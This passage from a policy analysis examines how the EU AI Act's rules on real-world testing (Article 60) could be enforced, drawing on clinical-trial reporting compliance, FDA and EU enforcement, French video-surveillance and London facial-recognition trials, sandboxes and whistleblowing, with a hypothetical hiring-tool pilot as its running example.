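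But the size of the test is only a planned figure, and it may be far out of date by the time a complaint arrives. A short monthly report to the authority would fix this. California now requires similar reports for system failures in test vehicles. Brückner could state how many people Linde had interviewed, which versions it had used, how many calls had failed and how many applicants had complained or withdrawn. If 60 hiring tests were running at once and each report took three minutes to read, an official could read them all in three hours a month.

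## Penalties and the capacity to enforce

Companies could ignore a monthly report as easily as a register entry if they faced no consequences. The best evidence on unenforced disclosure duties comes from American clinical trials. Sponsors normally have a year to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them more than $10,000 for each day a result is late.

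### Thousands of late results and no fines

For a decade, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered, until a detailed regulation settled most of these arguments in 2017. The first results under it were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked the whole register in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded it every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and used software to work out which trials the regulation covered, when each result was due and whether the sponsor had submitted it. To avoid accusing anyone wrongly, they left out trials with an official certificate of delay and those whose entries were too incomplete to judge.

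By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%) on time and 964 late, and had not reported any for the other 1,523. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

Companies had about three times the odds of universities and hospitals of reporting on time. The sponsors with the most registered trials had almost twelve times the odds of the smallest ones. The US government had the worst record of any sponsor type, reporting only 31.4% of its trials on time. But once a result was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This may be because late universities are mostly disorganised, while late companies more often have something to hide, but the study can't show this.

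More recent figures look slightly better. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results on the register, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 study. The agency selected the trials differently, which may explain part of the difference, and its figure doesn't show how many results arrived on time. On 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering more than 3,000 trials.

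According to FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, the agency first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If it then finds a violation, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before risking a fine. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices. The agency issued the first of the eight in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. In July 2026, its public table showed no fine against any of the eight recipients.

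*FDA leaves $10 billion in fines uncollected* (TranspariMED, 2020) estimated how much the agency could have charged in fines by then. The FDA has continued to send noncompliance letters, but there is still no sign of a fine. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the latest letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

In February 2020, a federal court rejected the US government's view that the law on reporting trial results exempted many older trials of products that were not yet approved when the trial ended. The case, *Seife v. HHS*, was brought against the US health department. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the duty to report therefore extends to trials from between 2007 and 2017, which the main public tracker of overdue results did not yet count in October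 2020. The ruling increased the number of results that sponsors owed, but enforcement still depended on the FDA penalizing sponsors that did not report them.

### What public pressure achieved in Europe

European sponsors have a similar record under the newer EU rules. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a 2026 study of the first 234 trials with results due on the EU portal. Sponsors had reported results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had published no substantive results for the other 98.

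The team also found 47 supposed results documents that omitted a main outcome, the number of participants or both. In some cases it could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner concludes that regulators never checked the contents, so an official who only counted uploaded files would have greatly overestimated compliance.

National medicines agencies can penalise sponsors for missing results, but Bruckner was still asking when one would issue the first fine. On 15 June 2026, his organisation, TranspariMED, and 19 other health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) followed 17 days later. The regulators had started emailing sponsors about their duty to report and had built a tool that tracks missing results by country. They promised to publish the number of trials with results by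 the end of the year. Their response doesn't mention fines, though it says that national governments are considering further measures.

TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* praises the speed of this response but lists two gaps. The public still can't see at a glance which companies have failed to report, and nobody has taken responsibility for checking what sponsors upload. The United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on such checks. It is too early to say whether the emails have raised reporting rates.

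Similar reminders appear to have worked before. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* reported that regulators in six countries were contacting sponsors about past trials, an effort TranspariMED called "remarkably successful". It also reported that regulators in four other countries were doing little or nothing.

This kind of pressure depends on a public register and a deadline, and Article 60 provides neither. Bruckner's team could count missing results because anyone can read the EU trial register and work out when each trial's results are due. Even officials could not compile a list of missing results for AI tests.

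### When silence pays

A company that cares only about money will comply if the fine it can expect is larger than what it gains by keeping quiet:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the authority catches and fines the company, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain from silence. The chance *p* is the product of the chance that the authority finds out and the chance that it then imposes a fine.

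Suppose Brückner has a yearly turnover of €8 million. By running its pilot without a plan, an approval or a register entry, it saves €40,000 in legal fees, staff time and delay. The following figures are also invented, except for €240,000, which is 3% of Brückner's turnover and the maximum fine for a small company under the AI Act's main tier.

| Enforcement | Chance of discovery | Chance of a fine after discovery | Fine | Expected fine |
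|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 40% | €60,000 | €1,200 |
| Weak, but with the maximum fine | 5% | 40% | €240,000 | €4,800 |
| Better detection only | 50% | 40% | €60,000 | €12,000 |
| Better detection, regular and larger fines | 50% | 80% | €120,000 | €48,000 |

The expected fine exceeds €40,000 only in the last row. With weak enforcement, *p* is 5% × 40%, or 2%, so the fine would have to exceed €2 million to deter Brückner. That is a quarter of its turnover and more than eight times the maximum. Raising the maximum would have limits, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and a court might reject a €2 million fine for a missing form.

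For a very large company with a turnover of €50 billion, however, the maximum fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion, and even a 2% chance of paying it is an expected cost of €30 million. But it is hard to imagine the authority imposing the maximum for an unregistered test unless the test had also done serious harm.

The American trial record gives a rough upper limit on *p*, the chance of a fine, when a regulator never issues one. DeVito and colleagues found 2,487 trials that had breached the deadline, and the regulator had fined no one. If each breach carried the same independent chance of a fine, the rule of three puts that chance at no more than 3/2,487, or about 0.12%, with 95% confidence. The fine for a year's delay at $10,000 a day would be $3.65 million, so the expected fine would be at most about $4,400. A disappointing result could easily cost a company more than that in lost sales.

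Sponsors nevertheless reported almost two-thirds of the results in that study, so fear of fines can't be the only reason they comply. Many organisations report because they feel obliged to follow the law, because they want to publish, or because their compliance officers press them to. The formula is more useful for predicting how the sponsors of the remaining third will behave.

It also shows that medicine and AI have different enforcement problems. In medicine, a computer can list every overdue trial result overnight, so the chance of discovery is close to 100% and what is missing is the fine. An authority looking for unregistered AI tests has no such list, so it may be willing to fine Brückner but never learn that the pilot took place.

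### Which fines apply to Article 60

Article 99(4) of the AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties it lists. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. The list includes the main duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers, but not Article 60.

Registering a finished hiring tool is among the provider duties on the list, so a provider that fails to do it risks an EU-level fine once that duty applies. Because the list omits the registration of tests, a provider risks no such fine for failing to register a test on 1,800 real applicants.

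The amended Article 99(1), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, requires each country to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties in national law for "any infringement" of the Act. Countries can use warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines, and they must consider the economic viability of small companies. One country could therefore fine Brückner €100,000 for an unregistered test while a neighbouring country issued only a warning.

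The AI Office has a stronger position. The Digital Omnibus added Article 75c, under which the Office can impose the fines in Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed". This power covers only the systems the Office supervises, which include those built into very large online platforms and would include Linde if Brückner had developed the language model itself. The same missing entry would then have different consequences:

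| | Linde with a licensed model | Linde with Brückner's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | German authority | AI Office |
| Fine for an unregistered test | Depends on German law | Up to €240,000 |
| Daily penalty for ignoring an order | Depends on German law | Up to about €1,100 (5% of average daily turnover) |
| Must the authority publish its decision? | Depends on German law | Yes, with the company's name |

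The risk to nurses is the same in both columns. Lawmakers had a sensible reason to concentrate supervision of large model developers in one office, but that doesn't explain why only one regulator's list of fines should include breaches of Article 60. Adding Article 60 to Article 99(4) would remove the difference.

The Office also has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, which is useful for six-month pilots that may come to light only when a former employee talks.

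National authorities can already use one EU-level fine. Article 99(5) penalises companies that give an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover (again, the lower figure for small companies). If a German official asked Brückner in writing whether it had tested Linde on real applicants and the company falsely said no, it would risk a fine of up to €80,000, whatever penalty German law set for the missing entry. Sending that question to every known seller of hiring tools would cost very little and would give the authority a list of tests or, where a company lied, a breach with a fixed maximum fine.

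### When an unlawful test counts as a launch

A company that breaks the conditions of Article 60 also risks losing the exemption that keeps a test from counting as a launch. It would then have to meet all the rules for finished products.

From December 2027, this could be much more expensive than any penalty for a missing form. Suppose Brückner runs an unregistered test of Linde in March 2028. The authority could treat Linde as a high-risk system in service without the required technical documentation, risk management or conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). These are provider duties on the Article 99(4) list, so the missing registration would lead indirectly to fines, which Article 60 itself does not provide for. The authority could also order Brückner to withdraw Linde from the hospitals.

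The sanction may be too harsh to use often. Registration is one of eleven conditions for the exemption, and on a strict reading a company that registers two days late loses the exemption just as a company that hides the whole test does. An authority would hesitate to treat an otherwise careful pilot as an illegal launch because of a two-day delay, and a court would probably find that disproportionate. Without a milder penalty for small mistakes, officials may well do nothing about them.

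Before December 2027, the sanction has hardly any effect, because the provider duties it would trigger don't yet apply to hiring tools. It might even help Brückner. If an authority declared in June 2027 that the company's unregistered test was really a launch, Brückner could reply that Linde was therefore exempt, as a system already on the market before the high-risk rules apply.

This argument would let a company benefit from breaking the rules, so a court would look for a way to reject it. The Omnibus's recitals provide one by reserving the exemption for systems whose first unit was "lawfully" on the market or in service. An authority could argue that a pilot in breach of Article 60 was not lawful. Brückner could answer that no rule of the AI Act then prohibited launching Linde, so the breach concerned only a test that, in the authority's own view, never took place. Nobody has yet had to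 decide this question. For the next year, a company considering skipping registration faces more risk from data protection and employment law than from losing its exemption.

### Who would do the enforcing

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still waiting for a final national decision. Germany and Poland had no entry. A missing entry doesn't prove that a country has no authority, and more countries have probably named one since. But CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* also reported in February that several countries had not named theirs.

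These delays helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the high-risk rules. Lawmakers did not postpone Article 60, although it depends on the same authorities to read test plans and to approve and inspect the tests. If a country has no authority in place, it is unclear who could receive Brückner's plan, and therefore when the 30 days would begin.

Staffing is harder to assess because there seem to be no public figures to compare, although the Act requires countries to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. For the AI Office, the Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" and, in a recital, enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but both leave the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can recover the cost of its work from companies it finds in breach.

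A rough calculation shows how the 30-day limit could affect a small office. Suppose three officials spend 60% of their time on testing plans, and each plan takes one of them three working days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the office can review

3 × 21 × 0.6 / 3 ≈ 12 plans

in that time. If 20 plans arrive together, about eight will pass the deadline unread, and where tacit approval applies, those eight tests can go ahead. In August, with half the staff on holiday, the office could read only six.

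Even an office with enough staff for an average month can fall behind. If plans arrive at random at a rate of ten a month, about one month in five will bring more than twelve. Officials could spend half an hour on each plan and then study only the riskiest ones closely. They could also reply to an incomplete plan with questions, though it is unclear whether questions count as an answer and so stop the deadline from running.

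The deadline will also tend to make a stretched office spend its time on companies that follow the rules, because an unread plan from Brückner creates a visible problem on day 30 and a secret test at another company does not. In New York City, officials who relied on complaints and a light review of posted audits missed most of the problems that state auditors found.

### Permits for fields nobody had located

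Officials can authorise a trial without knowing what happens in it, as an audit published in December 2005 by the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general showed for genetically engineered crops. Companies that wanted to grow experimental versions of these crops outdoors needed a permit from the department or, for many lower-risk crops, had to notify it and wait for its acknowledgement.

The auditors found that the department lacked basic information about the trials it had authorised. It often did not know exactly where a crop was growing, because some applications gave only the state and county. After authorising a trial, it did not always check whether the company had planted anything. For trials under the notification procedure, it did not review the company's written containment plan beforehand. It also lacked some information about what happened to the plants after the trial,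 when seeds left in a field could still spread.

These companies had applied, and the department had files on their trials, but an inspector can't visit a field without knowing where it is. Article 60 could produce similarly incomplete files. Companies must tell the authority when a test stops, but no rule requires them to report that an approved test has begun. Brückner's entry mentions eleven sites in Saxony without naming them. If the plan is no more specific, an inspector would have to ask Brückner for the addresses before making an unannounced visit. A one-line notice on the first day of the test, with the address of each site, would prevent this.

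### Does leniency buy cooperation?

Regulators often prefer to start gently, for good reasons. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, argue that most trial results go missing through failures of process, such as when staff leave, nobody knows whose job the report was, or the original sponsor no longer exists. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, gave a more sinister explanation, accusing companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results".

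Other evidence fits their account at least partly. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* surveyed American academic centres and found that 81.5% of those with more than 1,000 register entries had an electronic system for managing compliance, compared with 27.9% of those with fewer than 100. Small sponsors were also by far the worst at reporting on time in the 2019 data. A fine may make a disorganised hospital more careful, but a reminder and a better computer system would be cheaper.

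In a reply quoted by Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer health newsletter, the FDA said it seeks voluntary compliance because legal action can be "resource intensive and time-consuming". According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices after a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, but refused to start imposing fines. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* reported that European medicines regulators gave a similar reason.

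Pre-notice letters do seem to work on the sponsors who get them. UAEM's *Clinical Trials Campaign* found that 52 of the 57 known recipients had supplied the missing information by August 2021. These recipients were not a random sample, and the letters mentioned possible fines, so the 91% rate may not hold for every sponsor. But it is far above the general reporting rate, and UAEM had no reason to overstate how well the letters work, since it wants tougher enforcement.

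The trial record therefore supports sending offenders a personal letter before fining them, but not leaving most of them alone. The FDA sent 232 pre-notices in about 13 years, or roughly 18 a year. At that rate, it would need more than 160 years to write to the sponsors of the 3,000 trials it identified in March 2026. The bulk reminder that month reached them all at once and could have gone out years earlier. Early patience did not lead to steady improvement either, since on-time reporting had stopped rising by mid-2018.

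It is also unclear how long warnings will remain effective if no fine ever follows. Sponsors can see that the fines column in the FDA's public table is empty. Regulators in other fields do collect penalties when they have strong evidence, as they did from Cruise over its crash report, but a company deciding whether to post a trial result has no such example to worry about.

Patience makes sense for AI tests while the EU database is unfinished and companies are still working out which rules apply. A German official who finds Brückner's entry out of date in 2027 should write to the company before considering a fine. But reminders can't address unregistered pilots, because an authority can only write to companies it knows about. The FDA could write to 2,200 sponsors because their trials were already on the register.

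The authority could instead give a warning to a company that registers a test late on its own initiative, and a fixed fine of, say, €100,000 to one whose test an inspector discovers. Brückner would then have a reason to correct an honest mistake quickly, even halfway through the test. The strength of that reason would depend on the likelihood of an inspection.

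## What approval, inspection and independent evaluation add

Inspectors can discover a secret test only after it has started. An authority that reviews tests in advance can stop a dangerous one from starting, as American drug regulators have done for decades.

### The FDA's 30 days

Before a company gives an unapproved drug to people in the United States, it normally sends the FDA the results of animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, the trial's full protocol and the qualifications of the doctors involved. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The EU likewise allows AI tests to go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days.

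The American rule is safer because other safeguards accompany it. Toxicologists, chemists, doctors and statisticians read the application, and detailed regulations specify what it must contain, whereas the AI Act defines a testing plan in one sentence. An ethics committee must also expressly approve the trial, so somebody independent would have read the protocol even if the FDA missed its deadline. The EU rule doesn't guarantee this for Linde. The drug company must also submit important protocol changes to the FDA before making them, and report within seven days any unexpected death that the drug may have caused.

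Officials use the power to stop trials. Lapteva and Pariser (2016), in *Investigational New Drug applications*, found that the FDA had put about 9% of one year's new applications on hold. A regulator that only received register entries would not have stopped any of those trials. Nobody knows how many of them would have hurt someone, since a hold can also mean that the application lacked important information.

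Ethics committees vary in how strict they are. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that it had invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then asked three commercial ethics committees to approve a trial. Two refused and one approved. Three committees are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a company that can choose its committee needs only one lenient one. If the EU added ethics review to Article 60, it would be better for the authority to assign the committee.

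Two bodies can approve a trial and still miss a serious danger. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after their first dose of TGN1412, an experimental antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys. Both the British regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. Reviewers can only judge the evidence they have, and for Linde that would be mostly laboratory tests, which can't show how a tired recruiter will use a score.

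American medical device rules offer a useful model for less risky AI. A company that thinks its device poses no significant risk can skip the FDA application, but it must explain its reasoning to an ethics committee, which can disagree and force it to apply. Under a similar rule, someone outside Brückner would check the company's view that its transcription tool, Linde Notes, is not high-risk. That would cost much less than fully reviewing every harmless tool.

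### France's video surveillance trial

Approving a test doesn't show officials how it turned out. For that, they need either the developer's own report or an independent study, like the one France arranged for its trial of algorithmic video surveillance.

A French law of 19 May 2023 allowed the police, transport companies and some others to run software on security camera footage at large events. The software alerted staff to problems such as intrusions, dangerous crowding, abandoned objects and fires, but did not identify individuals. Parliament also created an evaluation committee, the Comité d'évaluation, whose members visited sites during the Paris Olympics and collected figures from the four organisations testing the software: the Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The committee reported its findings in *Expérimentation de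 traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

The software's performance depended heavily on the task. These are RATP's figures for the Olympics, with the percentages calculated from its counts:

| Task | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false | Alerts of practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in forbidden areas | 1,222 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| Abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
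| Dangerous crowding | 305 | 41 | 12% | 1 |

Only 14 of RATP's 2,085 alerts (0.7%) were of practical use, partly because so many police and security staff were already on site during the Olympics. Many correct alerts were useless. At SNCF, 102 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Games were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning or maintenance equipment. The software also mistook station furniture, puddles and homeless people for abandoned luggage.

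Other tasks went even worse. Before the operational phase, the Paris police dropped the detection of people who had fallen over, because the software confused them with any object of a similar size. In Cannes, illuminated signs set off the fire detector, and fountains at sunrise could too. During the film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff were able to check 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Results improved later in the year, after the city chose better camera positions and adjusted the settings. The software did not learn during the trial, so its users deserve most of the credit for the improvement.

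A register entry written before the Games could not have included any of this. It might have listed "detection of abandoned objects" and "detection of intrusions" without indicating that one worked about four times as badly as the other.

The committee learned much less about events the software missed. Counting them requires people to watch the same footage, which the operators rarely did. RATP's 1,222 correct intrusion alerts could therefore cover nearly every intrusion or only a quarter of them. SNCF looked into a crowding problem at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have seen it. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of footage and wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform. Some operators made occasional checks, but the Paris police made none until the committee asked them to verify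 one day's results.

Staged events would work well for AI tests in general. An evaluator could have actors record identical answers to Linde's questions in different accents, then compare the scores. Since only the accent differs, a few dozen pairs might reveal a bias that would take thousands of real applicants to detect in job offers. Brückner could do this itself, but an outsider has less reason to stop after a reassuring first batch.

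### What lawmakers did with the evaluation

The committee called the system's practical value "limited but real" and concluded that neither its design nor its use infringed civil liberties. It left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

They had already tried to extend the trial by adding a clause to a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck that clause down in April 2025 because it had no connection to the original bill, according to the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The trial had by then expired, on 31 March. A summary by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it, and leaned towards an extension. A report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, also concluded that it was too early to judge.

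A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics then revived the trial until 31 December 2027, according to the explanation of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. Within months, the government's security bill, known as RIPOST, proposed extending the trial to the end of 2030. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, in *Amendement N°CL318*, persuaded a parliamentary committee to delete the extension, arguing that evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective. The final text restored the extension. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, RTL reported in *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026).

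La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the new law covers the surroundings of buildings and public places at particular risk, as well as events. Authorities can permit the surveillance for three months at a time, renewable for as long as the threat lasts. The group, which opposes the technology altogether, calls this a strategy of small steps and says it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will continue.

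It was reasonable to extend a trial that had produced too little evidence, especially since the Games were an unusual setting. But lawmakers could have required the missing measurements as a condition of the extension, and there is no sign that they did. They widened the trial before anyone knew how many events the software missed. If weak results always justify more testing, operators have little reason to measure carefully, and the trial could go on indefinitely. The original law would have been stronger if it had stated which results would end the trial, as Brückner's plan does by stating the rate of failed calls that would stop the test of Linde.

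### London's facial recognition trials

The Metropolitan Police in London ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list and alerted officers to possible matches. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended the last six, with access to control rooms and briefings, and published their findings in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

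Fussey and Murray could assess 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as implausible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been misidentified. Fussey and Murray could therefore confirm only eight of the 42 alerts, or 19%, as correct.

The police called the report negative and unbalanced, and said that the software made a mistake with only about one face in 1,000. Both figures can be true, because the police counted errors as a share of all faces scanned and the researchers counted them as a share of alerts. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, three of them are wanted, and the software spots two of the three. If it also wrongly flags one person in 1,000, it produces about ten false alerts. About 99.9% of passers-by cause no false alert, but ten of the twelve alerts are wrong. The police figure is more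 relevant to someone deciding whether to walk down the street, and the researchers' figure to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. If the police had registered the trials and had to give an error rate, they would presumably have given only their own figure.

Fussey and Murray also observed problems that error rates don't measure. Some watch lists were out of date, so officers could stop people whose cases the courts had already dealt with. Officers tended to assume that they should act on an alert, which weakened the human check. The researchers thought a court might well find the trials unlawful. No court ruled on them, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that another force, South Wales Police, had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on a watch list.

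The Metropolitan Police announced regular use of facial recognition in January 2020, six months after the report. Like the French committee, the researchers could reveal a problem but couldn't make anyone fix it. They also depended on the police for access. A company with something to hide would not have granted access, so an authority that wants independent evaluation of risky tests has to make it a condition of approval.

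### Working alongside the developer

In a regulatory sandbox, officials follow a project from the start. Under the European Commission's draft rules for AI sandboxes, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the authority and the developer would agree a plan covering the project's aims, timetable and safeguards, including the testing plan if the system is to be tried on real people. The authority would keep records of the work and could ask for more information when it needed it for supervision. At the end, an exit report would set out the results and what the authority had learned.

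If Linde were in a sandbox, an official could ask in the second week why so many calls were failing and suggest a different way to count them. That would be much more useful than learning the "final outcomes" from a letter after the test.

A sandbox can take only a few companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority received 146 applications for the first two rounds of its financial sandbox and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for its AI sandbox in 2025. If Germany took 12 a year and companies ran 150 tests of hiring tools alone, the sandbox would cover at most 8% of those tests.

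That 8% would probably not be the riskiest. The draft's selection criteria include how innovative a system is, whether its developer faces regulatory difficulties and how much the authority could learn, but not how badly the system might hurt people. Companies also have to apply, and careless ones are less likely to do so. Sandboxes are therefore useful for teaching officials what goes wrong in tests, but they are a poor way to supervise most of them.

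The AI Act exempts a sandbox participant from fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for damage. That is fair to the company, but officials who helped to design a test may be slow to admit that it is going badly. The draft partly guards against this by providing that leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval of the product. Article 60 also requires an entry in the EU database only for tests outside sandboxes, so a Polish official might find no record there of a German sandbox test.

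Many companies will have to wait for a sandbox in any case. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives each country until 2 August 2027 to have at least one running, a year later than originally required. Countries may share a sandbox. The AI Office may open its own, but only for systems it supervises, and Linde isn't one of them. Brückner's test starts in March 2027, and the draft allows authorities three months just to answer an application.

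### Employees, applicants and logs

All these arrangements work best when developers disclose their tests. Otherwise, an authority depends largely on reports from people inside the company or people affected by the test.

Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks the rules. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees had revealed 17% of the alleged frauds it examined at large American companies, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Most of the named employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result. Investigators may pay more attention to fraud than to an unregistered pilot, but in both cases staff can see what an outsider can't.

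The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation, and an employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove it had another reason. An engineer at Brückner could therefore tell the German authority directly about a secret pilot. The authority would normally have three months to tell her what it had done, or six in complicated cases. A six-month test could be over by then, so tips about tests in progress need a faster procedure.

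Applicants can complain too, but they first have to realise that something is wrong. The French committee found that the public had received too little information about the cameras, and thought the very small number of comments also raised questions. An authority shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that a test is safe unless it knows that people understood they were part of the test. A text message after each interview, with the test's number and a link to the authority's complaint form, would cost Brückner almost nothing.

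A complaint is far more useful if the evidence still exists. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order a company to preserve data and give access to its AI system, and the Office can act on a complaint before opening a formal investigation. National authorities don't seem to have an equally explicit power to order preservation, so the German authority should set preservation requirements when it approves the plan. It could require Brückner to keep call logs for six months after the test, remove names from them, and delete the logs of applicants who withdraw. This would take some storage and create a privacy risk, but without the logs an inspector would have only the company's summary.

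### The case against adding more

Every safeguard described so far delays tests, and delay can hurt people as well as companies. If Linde helps more nurses find jobs, as Anna seems to have helped applicants in the Philippines, a year's delay means a year of worse decisions by human interviewers. Nobody complains about missing a job offer because a tool never reached the market, so an official who blocks a good test faces much less criticism than one who allows a bad test, and will tend to be too cautious.

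The EU's approval rules for drug trials, which a directive harmonised from 2004, are a worrying precedent. When the European Commission proposed replacing the directive in 2012, it reported that applications for trials had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011. The average delay before a trial could start had risen by 90%, to 152 days, and companies needed about twice as many staff to handle the approval process. The Commission accepted that the directive was not the only cause of the fall in applications, but it had no doubt that the rules had made trials slower and more expensive.

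Small companies suffer most because the paperwork costs much the same whatever their size. A large software company can spread a lawyer's fee over hundreds of customers, but Brückner has only two customers. A company testing an AI medical device may also have to describe the same study to a health authority, an ethics committee, a data protection officer and the AI authority, each with its own form. Developers can also test elsewhere, as Uber did when it moved its cars to Arizona. Brückner could test Linde in German in Zurich, outside the EU. The first EU applicants to encounter the product would then be Saxon nurses, after its launch, and the German authority would have learned nothing from the test.

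The Omnibus follows similar reasoning. Its recitals state that the Act had proved more burdensome than expected, and that lawmakers extended real-world testing to more products "to foster innovation", subject to safeguards. Wider testing can be good for safety as well as for business. A fault found among 900 consenting applicants harms far fewer people than one found among 100,000 customers, but companies will skip testing if it is more burdensome than launching.

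These objections are strong against a slow approval procedure, but they hardly apply to registration. No figures seem to exist for the cost of an Article 60 entry. The closest evidence is a 2016 estimate by the US health department that registering a clinical trial takes about eight hours and submitting its results about 40. The American form is much longer than Annex IX, but even if Brückner needed eight hours, at €80 an hour the entry would cost €640. That is less than 2% of the €40,000 assumed earlier for the plan, the approval and the entry together. Reporting results would cost more, though Brückner will have to analyse them for its own purposes anyway.

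The most expensive safeguards should therefore go to the few tests where mistakes would be serious and hard to reverse. A pilot with 60 applicants in which a recruiter decides independently of the score may need only a registry entry and a quick check. A test that scores thousands of people or uses police cameras in a busy street could justify expert review, an outside evaluator and preserved logs. Sending a single form to every authority involved would remove much of the duplication, and the Omnibus has begun this by merging the testing plan with the sandbox plan. It is harder to prevent developers from moving trials abroad, but this has limits for AI because a hospital in Leipzig may reasonably doubt results from Zurich.

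The following table compares what an authority learns under each arrangement and whether the arrangement gives anyone the power to act. Judgements marked "E" rest mainly on evidence from trials or comparable fields, and those marked "A" rest mainly on argument or the wording of the rules.

| Arrangement | Does the authority know of the test? | Can it judge the risk beforehand? | Can it notice harm during the test? | Can it learn the result? | Does it bring power to act? |
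|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration under Article 60 | If the company files (E) | Barely (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
| Expert review and ethics approval | If the company applies (E) | Often, but not always (E) | Only with later reports (A) | Only with a duty to report (E) | Yes, it can stop the start (E) |
| Independent evaluation | Only if someone arranges it (E) | Rarely (A) | Partly; missed events are hard to count (E) | Yes (E) | No (E) |
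| Supervised sandbox | Yes, for the few admitted (E) | Yes (A) | Probably (A) | Yes, from the exit report (A) | Yes (A) |
| Whistleblowers and complaints | Sometimes, even if the company hides it (E) | Rarely (A) | Sometimes, if people know they are in a test (E) | Sometimes (A) | No, but they can prompt action (A) |
| Inspection with access to logs | Only if it knows where to look (E) | No (A) | Yes, if the logs show the harm (E) | Yes, if the logs survive (A) | Yes, with powers to suspend (E) |
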